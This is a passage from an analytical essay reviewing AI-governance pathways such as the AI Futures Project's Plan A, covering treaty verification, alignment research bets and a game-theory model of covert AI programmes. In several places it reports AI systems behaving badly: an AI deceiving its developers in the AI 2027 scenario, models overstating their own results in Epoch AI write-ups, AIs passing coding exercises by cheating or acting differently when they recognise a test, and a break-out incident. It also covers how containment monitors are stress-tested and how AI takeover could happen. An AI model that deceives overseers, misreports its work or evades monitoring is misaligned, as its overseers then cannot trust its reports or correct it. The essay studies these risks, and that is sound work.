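Supporters of ambitious plans reply that crises make governments act much faster. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at the time shapes what comes next. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz gives the example of 2020, when governments closed all businesses they considered non-essential, told people to stay at home and handed out trillions in cash, which almost nobody would have thought possible in January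 of that year.

The example shows that politicians can drop their objections within weeks, which is a good answer to a critic who says Congress would never act quickly. How fast the rest of a plan can go depends on what was causing the delay.

How quickly a law takes effect can depend on the systems already in place. Congress approved pandemic payments in late March 2020, and by mid-April many Americans had the money in their bank accounts because the tax authority already had their account details. The same law expanded unemployment benefits, but these went through state offices, some of which used computer systems that were decades old, and many people waited weeks or months.

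The vaccine programme also depended on decades of earlier work on the technology behind the vaccines. The American government announced the original Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The government also saved time by paying manufacturers to start production before the trials ended, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away.

A verification programme could use the same method. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then having experts attack the devices, and only then manufacturing them. They recommend this order because it uses people's limited time efficiently, but in an emergency a government could pay for the waste caused by overlapping the steps. The schedule above would shorten from 39 months to 33 if manufacturers started while the experts were still looking for faults.

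The comparison with vaccines is limited because inspection devices, unlike vaccines, have to work against a government that may spend billions of dollars trying to defeat them. A fault discovered after installation could let that government cheat for months while its rival felt safe. Officials could tolerate a few pandemic payments going to the wrong people, but would be much less willing to tolerate mistakes in inspection.

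Most of the fast measures of 2020 also needed only one government's consent. Agreements between governments took longer, even in the same crisis. Members of the World Health Organization began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025. That agreement involved almost every country, so two governments might be quicker, but it did not give foreign inspectors access to anyone's most valuable technology, which could take longer to negotiate.

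Scher and Thiergart come close to testing the argument because they assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even so, they conclude that the vast majority of the methods they examined would first need years of research and development. They expect that governments could still verify many agreements at short notice, mainly by opening their data centres to inspectors. This suggests that a crisis would produce intrusive inspections sooner than sophisticated ones.

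A crisis can only speed up work that remains to be done when it arrives. In Plan A, growing alarm leads to the deal in 2029, but the crash programme has to start earlier, when fewer people are alarmed. The alarm of 2029 can't explain why Congress paid for sensors in 2027. Mowshowitz similarly argues that better planning for the pandemic in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone dismissed the idea. The argument from crises is therefore also a reason to prepare early, and anyone who relies on it in a pathway should say who will do the preparation and who will pay for it.

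### From a science of alignment to a handover

Some steps shouldn't go faster even if they could. Ngo objects to the speed of the handover in Plan A, where researchers have a science of alignment in 2038 and governments hand control to AI systems in 2040.

A reviewer can assume that researchers solve alignment by 2038 and list what would have to happen in the next two years. Other teams would need to check the results, including teams in countries that distrust the country where the work was done. The US and Chinese governments would have to accept the findings and decide what the AI systems may refuse to do. In Alexander's description, people would still make everyday policy, but AI systems would have the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The two governments would have to revise the Biden–Xi agreement on human control of that decision, then change their laws and rebuild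 some of their most closely guarded military systems.

The team could reply that past treaties are a poor guide to 2038. By then, AI systems as capable as the top human experts would be doing the research, and in the story trustworthy AI forecasters help voters and politicians make better decisions. AI help could greatly shorten the technical checks, but it would do less to persuade people, because anyone who doubts that AI systems are safe to put in charge has reason to doubt AI systems that recommend it.

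There are also reasons not to wait for decades. Alexander points out that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret AI projects easier over time. But he admits that the AI systems begin their climb to superintelligence soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and he thinks that if they said they needed until 2100, we should give them that time.

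The handover could wait until the checks had succeeded instead of happening on a set date. But if the risk of the deal failing is a little over 6 percent a year, as the team's estimate of its durability implies, three more years of checking would add roughly a 17 percent chance that it fails before the handover. That risk has to be weighed against the chance that the extra checks would find a serious fault. Governments might be able to rebuild a failed deal, but after the handover in Plan A they could no longer shut the AI systems down.

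## Finding the step that has no known way to happen

Schedules only help with steps that somebody knows how to carry out. Engineers can estimate how long a new sensor will take because they have built other sensors, but nobody can estimate how long aligning a superintelligence will take in the same way, because nobody has done anything close to it. A step like this is a miracle step if the pathway depends on it and nobody can describe how it would come about. Miracle steps are easy to miss in a finished pathway because "researchers solve alignment" can be written as briefly as "inspectors visit the data centres".

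A reviewer can ask four questions about each load-bearing step:

- What is the mechanism? The planner should be able to describe who does what, and why that would produce the result. If the step is a discovery, nobody can describe the answer in advance, but the planner can still describe how people would search for it and how they would recognise it.
- Has a smaller version worked? A method that has aligned weaker AI systems is some evidence, though less if stronger systems differ in ways that matter.
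- What would be an early sign of failure? It should be something people could notice years before the deadline, while they can still change course.
- What is the fallback? The planner should know what everyone would do if the step failed, and how long they could keep doing it.

A planner with weak answers can still include the step as a research bet if it is clearly labeled as one. An honest bet includes odds, a definition of success, and a date for reconsidering. "Researchers solve alignment by 2038" has none of these. A better version would be: "We give researchers a 40 percent chance of solving alignment by 2038. If no AI has passed these tests by 2035, governments should prepare for a longer pause." The 40 percent may be little better than a guess, but critics can dispute it, and the author can see that anything depending on this step has at most a 40 percent chance of happening on time.

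### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American company finds in late 2027 that its best AI has been deceiving it. The company shuts that AI down, brings in many more alignment researchers and goes back to models that reason in plain English. Within a few months it has an AI it can trust, and superintelligence follows in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that this ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is.

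The story does describe part of a mechanism, which Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the full version of his July interview. An AI that reasons in English is like a person who keeps forgetting what they were thinking and has to rely on notes. It would struggle to carry out a complicated plot without leaving traces in the notes that people could read. AI companies already do a smaller version of this by reading some of their models' written reasoning.

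The weak point is the time allowed. In the same interview, Kokotajlo called it crazy to think that anyone could solve alignment in three months. He gave several reasons:

- A capable AI with bad goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't simply test for the problem and fix what they find.
- Delays add up. Researchers may have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence.
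- Safety has a price. Reasoning in English might turn out to be, for example, five times less efficient than reasoning in a format that only the AI understands.

He expects the work to take more than a year, and thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did it. His earlier ending is therefore much too fast by his present standards.

The darker ending has similar timing. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recalls that an AI in that ending takes about two months to build a successor that shares its goals, doing ten years' worth of research in that time. But that AI only has to satisfy itself, whereas in the hopeful ending people have to check the work, and they can't think sixty times faster. They also have little extra time, because a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

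### OpenAI's four-year aim

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and the company promised them 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run a great many copies of it.

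The French AI safety centre CeSIA calls this approach a "meta plan" in its textbook. OpenAI would build an automated researcher that could solve alignment, on the theory that this would be easier than finding a complete solution itself. OpenAI had outlined the approach in 2022. It would train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people judge other AIs' work, and finally train AI to do alignment research.

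Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan, and that they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. This was reasonable, because critics can only look for a miracle step in a plan that somebody has written down.

The 2023 announcement answered some of the four questions. It outlined a mechanism, and human feedback had already made chatbots better behaved. The team also planned to train some misaligned models deliberately to test whether its methods would catch them. OpenAI said it was optimistic, though success was not guaranteed. It did not estimate the odds of success or describe a fallback plan in case the four years ran out.

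The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent. The four years don't end until July 2027, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo still described alignment as a deep unsolved problem.

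This history shows that a research step can fail for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's pathway depended on the company continuing to spend heavily on work that didn't help it compete with other companies. We can't tell from this whether automated researchers could solve alignment, because the team broke up before it could try. A reviewer should therefore ask who will still be paying for the work in its third year. Plan A addresses this by requiring all companies to stop at the same level of capability, so that none would fall behind by working on safety.

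### Plan A's AI researchers

Plan A uses OpenAI's idea on a far larger scale. In the mid-2030s, developers would run up to billions of AIs as capable as the top human experts, and put many of them to work on alignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo describes four stages:

1. Developers contain the AIs. AIs from other companies watch everything each AI does, and testers keep trying to get bad behaviour past them so that developers can find and fix the gaps.
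2. Researchers experiment. They change how they train AIs and see how the AIs' behaviour changes. For example, they have time to remove coding exercises that an AI can pass only by cheating. After a few years they have expert-level AIs that are honest in every situation anyone has tested.
3. These AIs do research. They look for new designs that people can understand from the ground up.
4. Researchers prove that a new AI will behave as intended, or come close to proving it. They can then trust each generation of AI to design the next.

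In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a "bootstraps problem" in which people have to get honest work out of AIs before they know how to make AIs honest. The team answers that containment should work on AIs no smarter than top experts, even if they are misaligned. An author from the AI Futures Project told a sceptical reader that if containment failed sooner, governments would need to pause at a lower level of capability.

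The first two stages have a clear mechanism, and companies already do weaker versions of both. The last two are a research bet, and Kokotajlo treats them that way. He thinks a reliable solution probably exists, though he accepts that it may not. If it does, he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as humans, would find it within a few years. He puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, but for this step he says only "probably". A number would help, especially because he says even that "probably" applies only if governments carry out the plan really well.

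The size of this workforce can make the step look safer than it is. Alexander mentions tens of billions of researcher-years. But during a five-year pause, an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a human could do 500 years of thinking, while the people supervising it would have only five. Greenblatt and Larsen recognised this problem in their rough alignment roadmap for Plan C, in which a leading company slows down by itself for some months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that they doubt smarter AIs would speed up research much beyond a certain point, because people would have to hold the AIs back until they understood the results. They also think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, which suggests that they don't expect a few months to be enough.

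### Converging on a wrong answer

Soares thinks humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. In comments quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he adds that the honest answer is likely that nobody should push to superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He expects people to ignore that answer and push on.

Researchers could easily go wrong here. Suppose AIs propose many solutions and human reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the approved solutions would be sound, depending on how often reviewers also approve unsound ones.

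| Solutions that are sound | Reviewers approve 20% of unsound ones | Reviewers approve 1% of unsound ones | Reviewers approve no unsound ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 48% | 100% |

In the top left case, reviewers who stopped at the first solution they approved would be wrong two times out of three. Harder problems require more reliable reviewers. A billion more AIs would give reviewers more solutions to look at, but wouldn't improve these percentages unless the AIs also had better ideas or helped reviewers find mistakes.

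Kokotajlo would reply that the AIs doing this work will be honest by then, so they will point out flaws in their own proposals. He reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, expect the plan to fail before that point, because decision-makers will approve AIs that only seem aligned and the honest workforce will never exist.

Kokotajlo and Soares largely agree about how Plan A would fail, but disagree about how likely that is. Kokotajlo says that once governments have adopted the plan, it is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI that they wrongly think is safe. He worries most about the first few years, and expects regulators to improve as they gain practice and learn from open research.

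Their disagreement also affects the fallback. Plan A lets governments extend the pause for as long as alignment remains unsolved. This is a good fallback if researchers know they haven't solved alignment, but if they have convinced themselves of a wrong solution, governments will end the pause on schedule.

The planners could test for this problem in advance by mixing proposals with known flaws in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approved one flawed proposal in five, a longer pause would do little good until reviewing improved. The planners could also give the same problem to separate teams that use AIs with different training. Disagreement would show that at least one team was wrong, but agreement would be only weak evidence that they were right, since they might share a mistake.

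### Can anyone check the answers?

A step in a pathway can come true even if nobody could explain beforehand how it would happen. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. Anyone who had written "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2026" into a pathway a few years earlier would have had no idea how the proof would go.

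But a planner could have said how people would recognise a proof. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It ran to 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read carefully, and the Lean community certified it the next day, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The right-hand column of the table describes this situation, in which reviewers never approve a wrong answer. More attempts can then only help, however many fail and whether or not the AI is honest about them.

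Some alignment work is like this. Developers can measure how often a monitor catches bad behaviour that testers have planted, and they can search training data for exercises that reward cheating. The last stage of Plan A is supposed to make alignment more like mathematics. In Alexander's best case, researchers replace today's systems with more mathematical ones and prove that these are aligned, or at least corrigible (they let people correct them).

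Lean can check that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one people needed. This wasn't a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on exactly what they wanted to prove. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned. If researchers chose a definition that left something out, Lean could confirm a proof that an AI met it, and the AI could still be dangerous. Choosing the definition takes judgment, and people and AIs could agree on a wrong one.

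AIs have also done worse at some research that experiments can score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task. One such test can't settle what AI will be able to do in 2035.

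The overstated write-ups are more worrying than the low scores because they can mislead the people who have to approve the work, whereas a low score is easy to see. Epoch AI could compare the models' work with a human result, but researchers working on an unsolved part of alignment would have no such result.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect this kind of work to be the bottleneck. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they worry most that AIs will be unable to do conceptual research on open-ended questions whose answers are hard to check, including questions in AI safety and philosophy. They suggest hiding known ideas from an AI and testing whether it can rediscover them, much as Epoch AI did, which would give planners an early sign of failure. The roadmap also lists ways such tests could mislead, for instance if an AI recognises the test and behaves differently, or learns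 to produce whatever scores well.

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as they improve their models. Researchers have been able to learn from each successive version of AI, so they haven't had to get everything right the first time. The Hugging Face break-out in July fits his view in that people noticed it and could respond. But Kokotajlo worries about failures that nobody notices, in an AI clever enough to wait. If weaker models reliably show the faults that stronger ones will have, Leike's method could work without anyone writing down a complete definition of alignment. If they don't, a long run of successful repairs could make people too confident.

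Plan A comes closest to a miracle step in its treatment of philosophy. One reader pointed out that the story's superintelligences are good enough at philosophy to help settle questions such as which experiences count as suffering, and asked how they became so. An author from the AI Futures Project agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author said that many people would have access to human-level AIs for many years and would hopefully make progress. This reply provides time and workers for the step, but no method and no way to tell whether the answers are right. It is still more useful to a reviewer than a confident claim would be, because it shows where the gap is.

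### AI advisers and political will

Plan A also needs voters and politicians to keep making good decisions through the 2030s. Alexander asks what would give them the political will, and writes that the team's "excuse" is AI forecasting. Today's forecasting tools would grow into a wide range of AI advisers, which voters, politicians and journalists would consult about the effects of different policies. Kokotajlo adds that honest advisers would make people harder to fool with propaganda, and that governments should ban AI designed to be extremely persuasive.

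Better forecasts could well lead to better decisions, but the mechanism gives people who distrust each other no reason to trust the same forecasts. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project doubted that the far left and the far right would agree on what a sane adviser sounds like. The reader also suggested that giving everyone an AI to protect them from persuasion might only shift the contest to AIs trying to persuade other AIs.

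Another reader imagined the American regulator a few years into the deal. It has 200 staff, because an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. An Indian company publishes a training method that seems to make its AI smarter, but the regulator is also dealing with complaints about biased European models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone calls the president, other companies have copied the method. The staff have good AI assistants. The reader thinks these would probably help a lot, but doubts they would fix the dysfunction.

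A planner could look for a smaller version that has worked, such as a legislature that dropped a popular policy because forecasters with a good record said it would fail. An early sign of trouble would be voters choosing advisers that agree with them. If the advisers disappointed everyone, ordinary politics would continue, and the inspections might too.

The timing is a bigger problem, because people can't rely on honest AI advisers until researchers know how to make AIs honest, which happens in the second stage of the alignment plan. So the advisers can't be the reason governments sign the deal in 2029, and they may not be ready in the early years, when Kokotajlo most fears that regulators will approve something dangerous. They would matter most later, if they concluded that nobody could safely build superintelligence and leaders had to decide whether to listen, though Soares expects that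 leaders wouldn't.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the scenario also forecasts reliable lie detection for both AIs and humans, which would help keep AIs, politicians and chief executives honest. This would be very useful, but it is another invention to check against the four questions. Without it, both the alignment work and the politics would suffer, so a reviewer shouldn't treat their chances of success as independent.

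### "We're doomed otherwise"

When a planner can't explain a step, they may defend it by saying that everything is lost without it. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Arnold reports that Yudkowsky objects to this defense and considers it worse to find reasons to believe that the assumption was never doubtful. Arnold's puzzle players did something similar when they gave their unlikely assumptions a 70 percent chance.

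The argument can be tested with a formula. If *p* is the chance that the assumption is true, then:

Chance that a plan succeeds = *p* × (its chance if the assumption is true) + (1 − *p*) × (its chance if the assumption is false)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is easy. One plan has a 50 percent chance of working if alignment is easy and no chance if it is hard, so its overall chance is 5 percent. Another plan has a 20 percent chance if alignment is easy and 4 percent if it is hard, so its overall chance is 2 percent plus 3.6 percent, or 5.6 percent. The second plan is slightly better, even though it would probably fail in either case.

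Someone who says that all is lost if alignment is hard is claiming that the 4 percent is zero. If that's true, the first plan is better, with a 5 percent chance of success against 2 percent, and it stays better however small *p* is. So the argument can be a good reason to choose a plan, but it depends on there being no hope at all in the hard case, which people tend to assert without examining. The chosen plan also still has a 5 percent chance of success, not 50 percent.

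The problem gets worse when a planner makes several such assumptions. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Each assumption may have seemed necessary at the time, but a planner who has made three should probably look for a different plan.

Acting on the assumption can also do harm. Arnold notes that some of the plans Yudkowsky complains about are reckless and would probably make things worse. For example, a company might decide that alignment has to be easy, because otherwise everyone is doomed, and race ahead. If alignment turned out to be hard but solvable with more time, the company would have used up that time.

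One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project gave a good defence of preparing for lucky cases. The reader argued that the situation is so bad that people should put most of their energy into planning for unlikely futures in which they get lucky. The reader called this "playing to our outs", a phrase from card games, where an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. Here the out is a sudden surge of political will to slow AI down, and somebody needs to have a plan ready if it comes.

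This avoids both mistakes in Yudkowsky's complaint. The reader doesn't claim the surge is likely, and loses little by preparing for it if it never comes. A card player who plays to an out also knows how many outs are left in the pack, and doesn't bet as if the next card were sure to be one.

Plan A is itself a bet on a certain range of futures. Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that the plan is justified only if alignment is hard enough that we need it and easy enough that researchers can finish before the deal breaks down. Suppose, for example, there is a 25 percent chance that researchers would need only a few months, a 35 percent chance that they would need several years, and a 40 percent chance that they would need longer than any deal would last. Plan A's extra time would make the difference in the second case. Plan A can reasonably focus on that case, but being less useful in the other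 two doesn't make them less likely.

They can also prepare for the case where the deal doesn't last long enough. Arnold has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions and work out what they would do if one were wrong. For Plan A, that could mean deciding in advance which results would lead governments to switch to a shutdown. Soares can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity making that switch. It would be easier if governments agreed on the warning signs before spending years and a great deal of money on the hope that those signs wouldn't appear.

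## Adding people who would cheat, resist or attack

Publishing a plan lets opponents find its weakest step and prepare for it, whereas it doesn't make a research problem any harder. Planners who work backward from a goal can easily leave opponents out, because they keep asking what the next step requires, and resistance isn't a requirement for any step.

### Why planners underrate competitors

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied a similar blind spot in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), using a business game. Each person in a group of 12 to 16 decided separately whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight entrants. The entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four and nine entered, the group of entrants made nothing overall, because the four who fit won $50 and the other five lost $50.

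Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. For some sessions, the researchers recruited volunteers by telling them that skill would help them earn money. The effect was strongest among these volunteers, and those who entered in skill rounds lost money on average.

The volunteers knew they had competitors and had to forecast how many people would enter. Many entered even when their own forecast implied that the average entrant would lose. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the volunteers had thought about their own skill but overlooked that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

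So a planner can mention opponents often and still underrate them. Plan A would send highly skilled inspectors to look for hidden chips, but a government that decided to hide chips would also choose skilled people to do it. The experiment used a simple game with small sums, so it can't show how much this tendency affects people who write policy scenarios.

### Giving each opponent a move

To correct for this, the reviewer asks who would be worse off if each step happened. The reviewer then works out the best countermove each of them could make with their money, votes, legal powers or weapons, assumes they make it, and runs the plan forward again from that point.

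If a step the plan depends on now fails, the planner can add a safeguard. But safeguards can create new opponents, so the reviewer has to go through the list again. Stricter inspections, for instance, make chips harder to hide but give both countries' armed forces a reason to oppose the deal.

Here are four steps from Plan A with an opponent added:

| Step | Who loses | Best countermove | If it works |
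|---|---|---|---|
| Countries declare their chips | A government that wants a secret reserve | Leave some chips out | It can run a small hidden project |
| Both countries stop at the same level of AI | A government that thinks it could win | Go further in secret, using its main data centres | Its rival may have only months to respond |
| Companies publish their research | The leading AI companies | Lobby for exemptions | China gains less from the deal |
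| The deal outlasts the president who signed it | Politicians whose supporters dislike it | Promise to withdraw | The race resumes, with more compute |

An opponent's best countermove is the one that best serves its own interests, which may not be the one that most harms the plan. For example, a Chinese government that was gaining a lot from American research might do better by keeping the deal than by breaking it. A critic can reject any plan by assuming that every opponent has unlimited skill and loses nothing by opposing it.

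The same exercise can reveal supporters. The AI Futures Project says that under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Those companies would have a good reason to defend the deal.

Other plans also need to account for people who would cheat, resist or attack. If the United States sabotaged Chinese AI projects, as in Plan B, China could retaliate against American ones. If the United States raced, as in Plan D, a rival that was losing could steal the leading models or attack the data centres. Chip makers would have more reason to resist a shutdown, Plan S, than Plan A, because a shutdown would cost them much of their business, while Plan A lets them go on selling.

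### A small hidden project

The best-developed countermove in Plan A is a covert project. Plan A assumes that China cheats as much as it can, by leaving some chips undeclared and using them to train a dangerous military AI.

*Introducing Plan A* reports the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of the companies that design and make chips.

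The team also puts the covert project at about 500,000 chips, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden share is 0.25 percent. At first, this seems to contradict the 1.5 percent that inspectors miss.

The 1.5 percent and 500,000 figures are consistent if the 1.5 percent refers only to China's chips, as Alexander applies it. China would then have about 33 million chips, roughly a sixth of the world's AI compute. A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the whole world's chips would have 3 million, six times the 500,000 figure.

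The team estimates that the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal, and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The team gives it around a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

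One reader couldn't see why the covert project would need ten years to do one year's work, since the deal begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived and everyone else was publishing their methods. The team answered that progress depends heavily on compute. Under Plan A, most progress is also meant to come from larger training runs, which a small project can't copy, and less from new methods, which it can.

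The estimate is sensitive to how much progress depends on compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would take 30 years to do a year's work. If quadrupling the compute only doubled the speed, the project would take about five and a half years. Published research could shorten the time in either case.

It also depends on how many chips inspectors miss. If they found 95 percent of China's chips, the covert project could have about 1.7 million, more than three times the team's figure. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of American export controls, including through universities and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. This isn't a direct test of Plan A, because the Chinese government doesn't currently have to declare those chips or deal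 with foreign inspectors. But it shows that sales records can give the wrong final owner, and chips already missing from the records are the easiest to leave undeclared.

Counting chips would matter much less if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very few of them. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project discussed a stricter alternative to Plan A, in which the two governments watch each other's researchers but keep the results from the public. If the researchers found such a method, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret. The reader asked what would then keep them in the deal, other than being too frightened of superintelligence to build it. The team thinks such a sudden leap is unlikely, because people have long looked for radically more efficient designs without finding one.

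A covert project could be more dangerous under Plan S than under Plan A. In Plan A, a country that hides 100,000 chips gains little, because everyone else has powerful AI too. If the rest of the world had stopped, the same chips could eventually give it a large lead. One reader objected that the country would still need to build robots and weapons to use that lead, and that other countries would notice the factories. This objection is reassuring only if a superintelligence would need a lot of industry before it became dangerous.

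The team concludes that a covert project is a serious risk, but a smaller one than the deal falling apart. It estimates about a 50 percent chance that the deal will fall apart by 2040.

### Cheating with a whole national programme

A government could also cheat with much more than a small reserve. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause, after which one secretly restarts its entire AI programme. Gan asks how long the other country would have to respond and how that time changes during the pause.

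In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning what the leader already knows. This learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 11 percent, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, not six.

Next, both countries pause. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a programme that restarts a year later does research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that starts after a year needs 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74 months.

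Gan then works out whether cheating would pay. Each country gets a score of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the other country catches the cheater in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Let *q* be the chance of this. Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement when:

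2.5 ≥ *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2

This holds when *q* is at least 32 percent. The countries need enough monitoring to reach that chance within the response window, so halving the window doubles the monitoring they need. But keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
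|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The two options become equally valuable at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering the cheating, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

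Gan finds that if monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable through month 31.8. At that point the calculation no longer applies, because the 36-month pause in Gan's example would end before a cheater could catch up. The cutoff therefore doesn't mean that deterrence fails.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. If Gan's equations held for that long and monitoring stayed at half price, cooperation would fail at about month 37. By month 60, a cheater could catch up in about one month.

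These dates depend too heavily on judgment to be quoted as forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's own judgments. He chose the growth of compute, the values of the outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the time the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI. Small changes in these inputs can move the dates by months. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control after a race instead of 50, the follower would be more tempted to cheat, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Gan also assumes very fast growth in compute, which would double every six months and so grow about a thousandfold in five years.

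The trend is more reliable than the dates. As long as both countries keep adding chips and their AI systems stay at the same level, a secret restart works faster the later it happens. A reviewer can therefore ask whether a plan's inspections get faster during the pause or only stay as good as they were at the start.

Plan A might have even less time than Gan's main example suggests. Its open research is supposed to let other countries catch up, so there may be no clear leader by 2035. If two countries are equal, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, and how long cooperation lasts depends on how big a lead the cheater needs before the other country can no longer respond. If it needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement never works.

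Gan treats being overtaken as a defeat, but it might not be. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the next major level of AI first. The follower gains from cheating only if it can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

Another problem is that, at the minimum level of monitoring the model requires, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. That much monitoring is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan does, but not one that is reckless or wants victory more. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, a burden that would far outweigh the agreement's value to either side.

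The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. Gan's scenario implies much higher risks than the ones he chose, with a race ending in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When he uses those higher risks, the leader would rather do nothing than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Persuading governments that superintelligence is extremely dangerous would help bring them to sign, but it could make it harder for them to deter each other afterwards.

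### Why the two estimates differ

The team's covert project needs more than a decade, while Gan's cheater needs a year or less. The covert project has a small stock of chips and has to reach a decisive advantage. Gan's cheater uses its whole programme, gains from every chip its country adds, and only has to overtake a rival that stopped while six months ahead.

Inspectors have to find the chips to prevent a covert project, but to prevent the cheating in Gan's model they have to know what the chips in declared data centres are computing, which is harder with present tools. Finding 98.5 percent of China's chips would be a great success against covert projects but would do little by itself against the cheating in Gan's model.

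Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But Gan's monitoring cost leaves out the secrets that inspections could expose, which governments may care about more than the money. Friedman points out that each side would have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and the rules about what counts as evidence, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying.

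### Chips stockpiled during the slowdown

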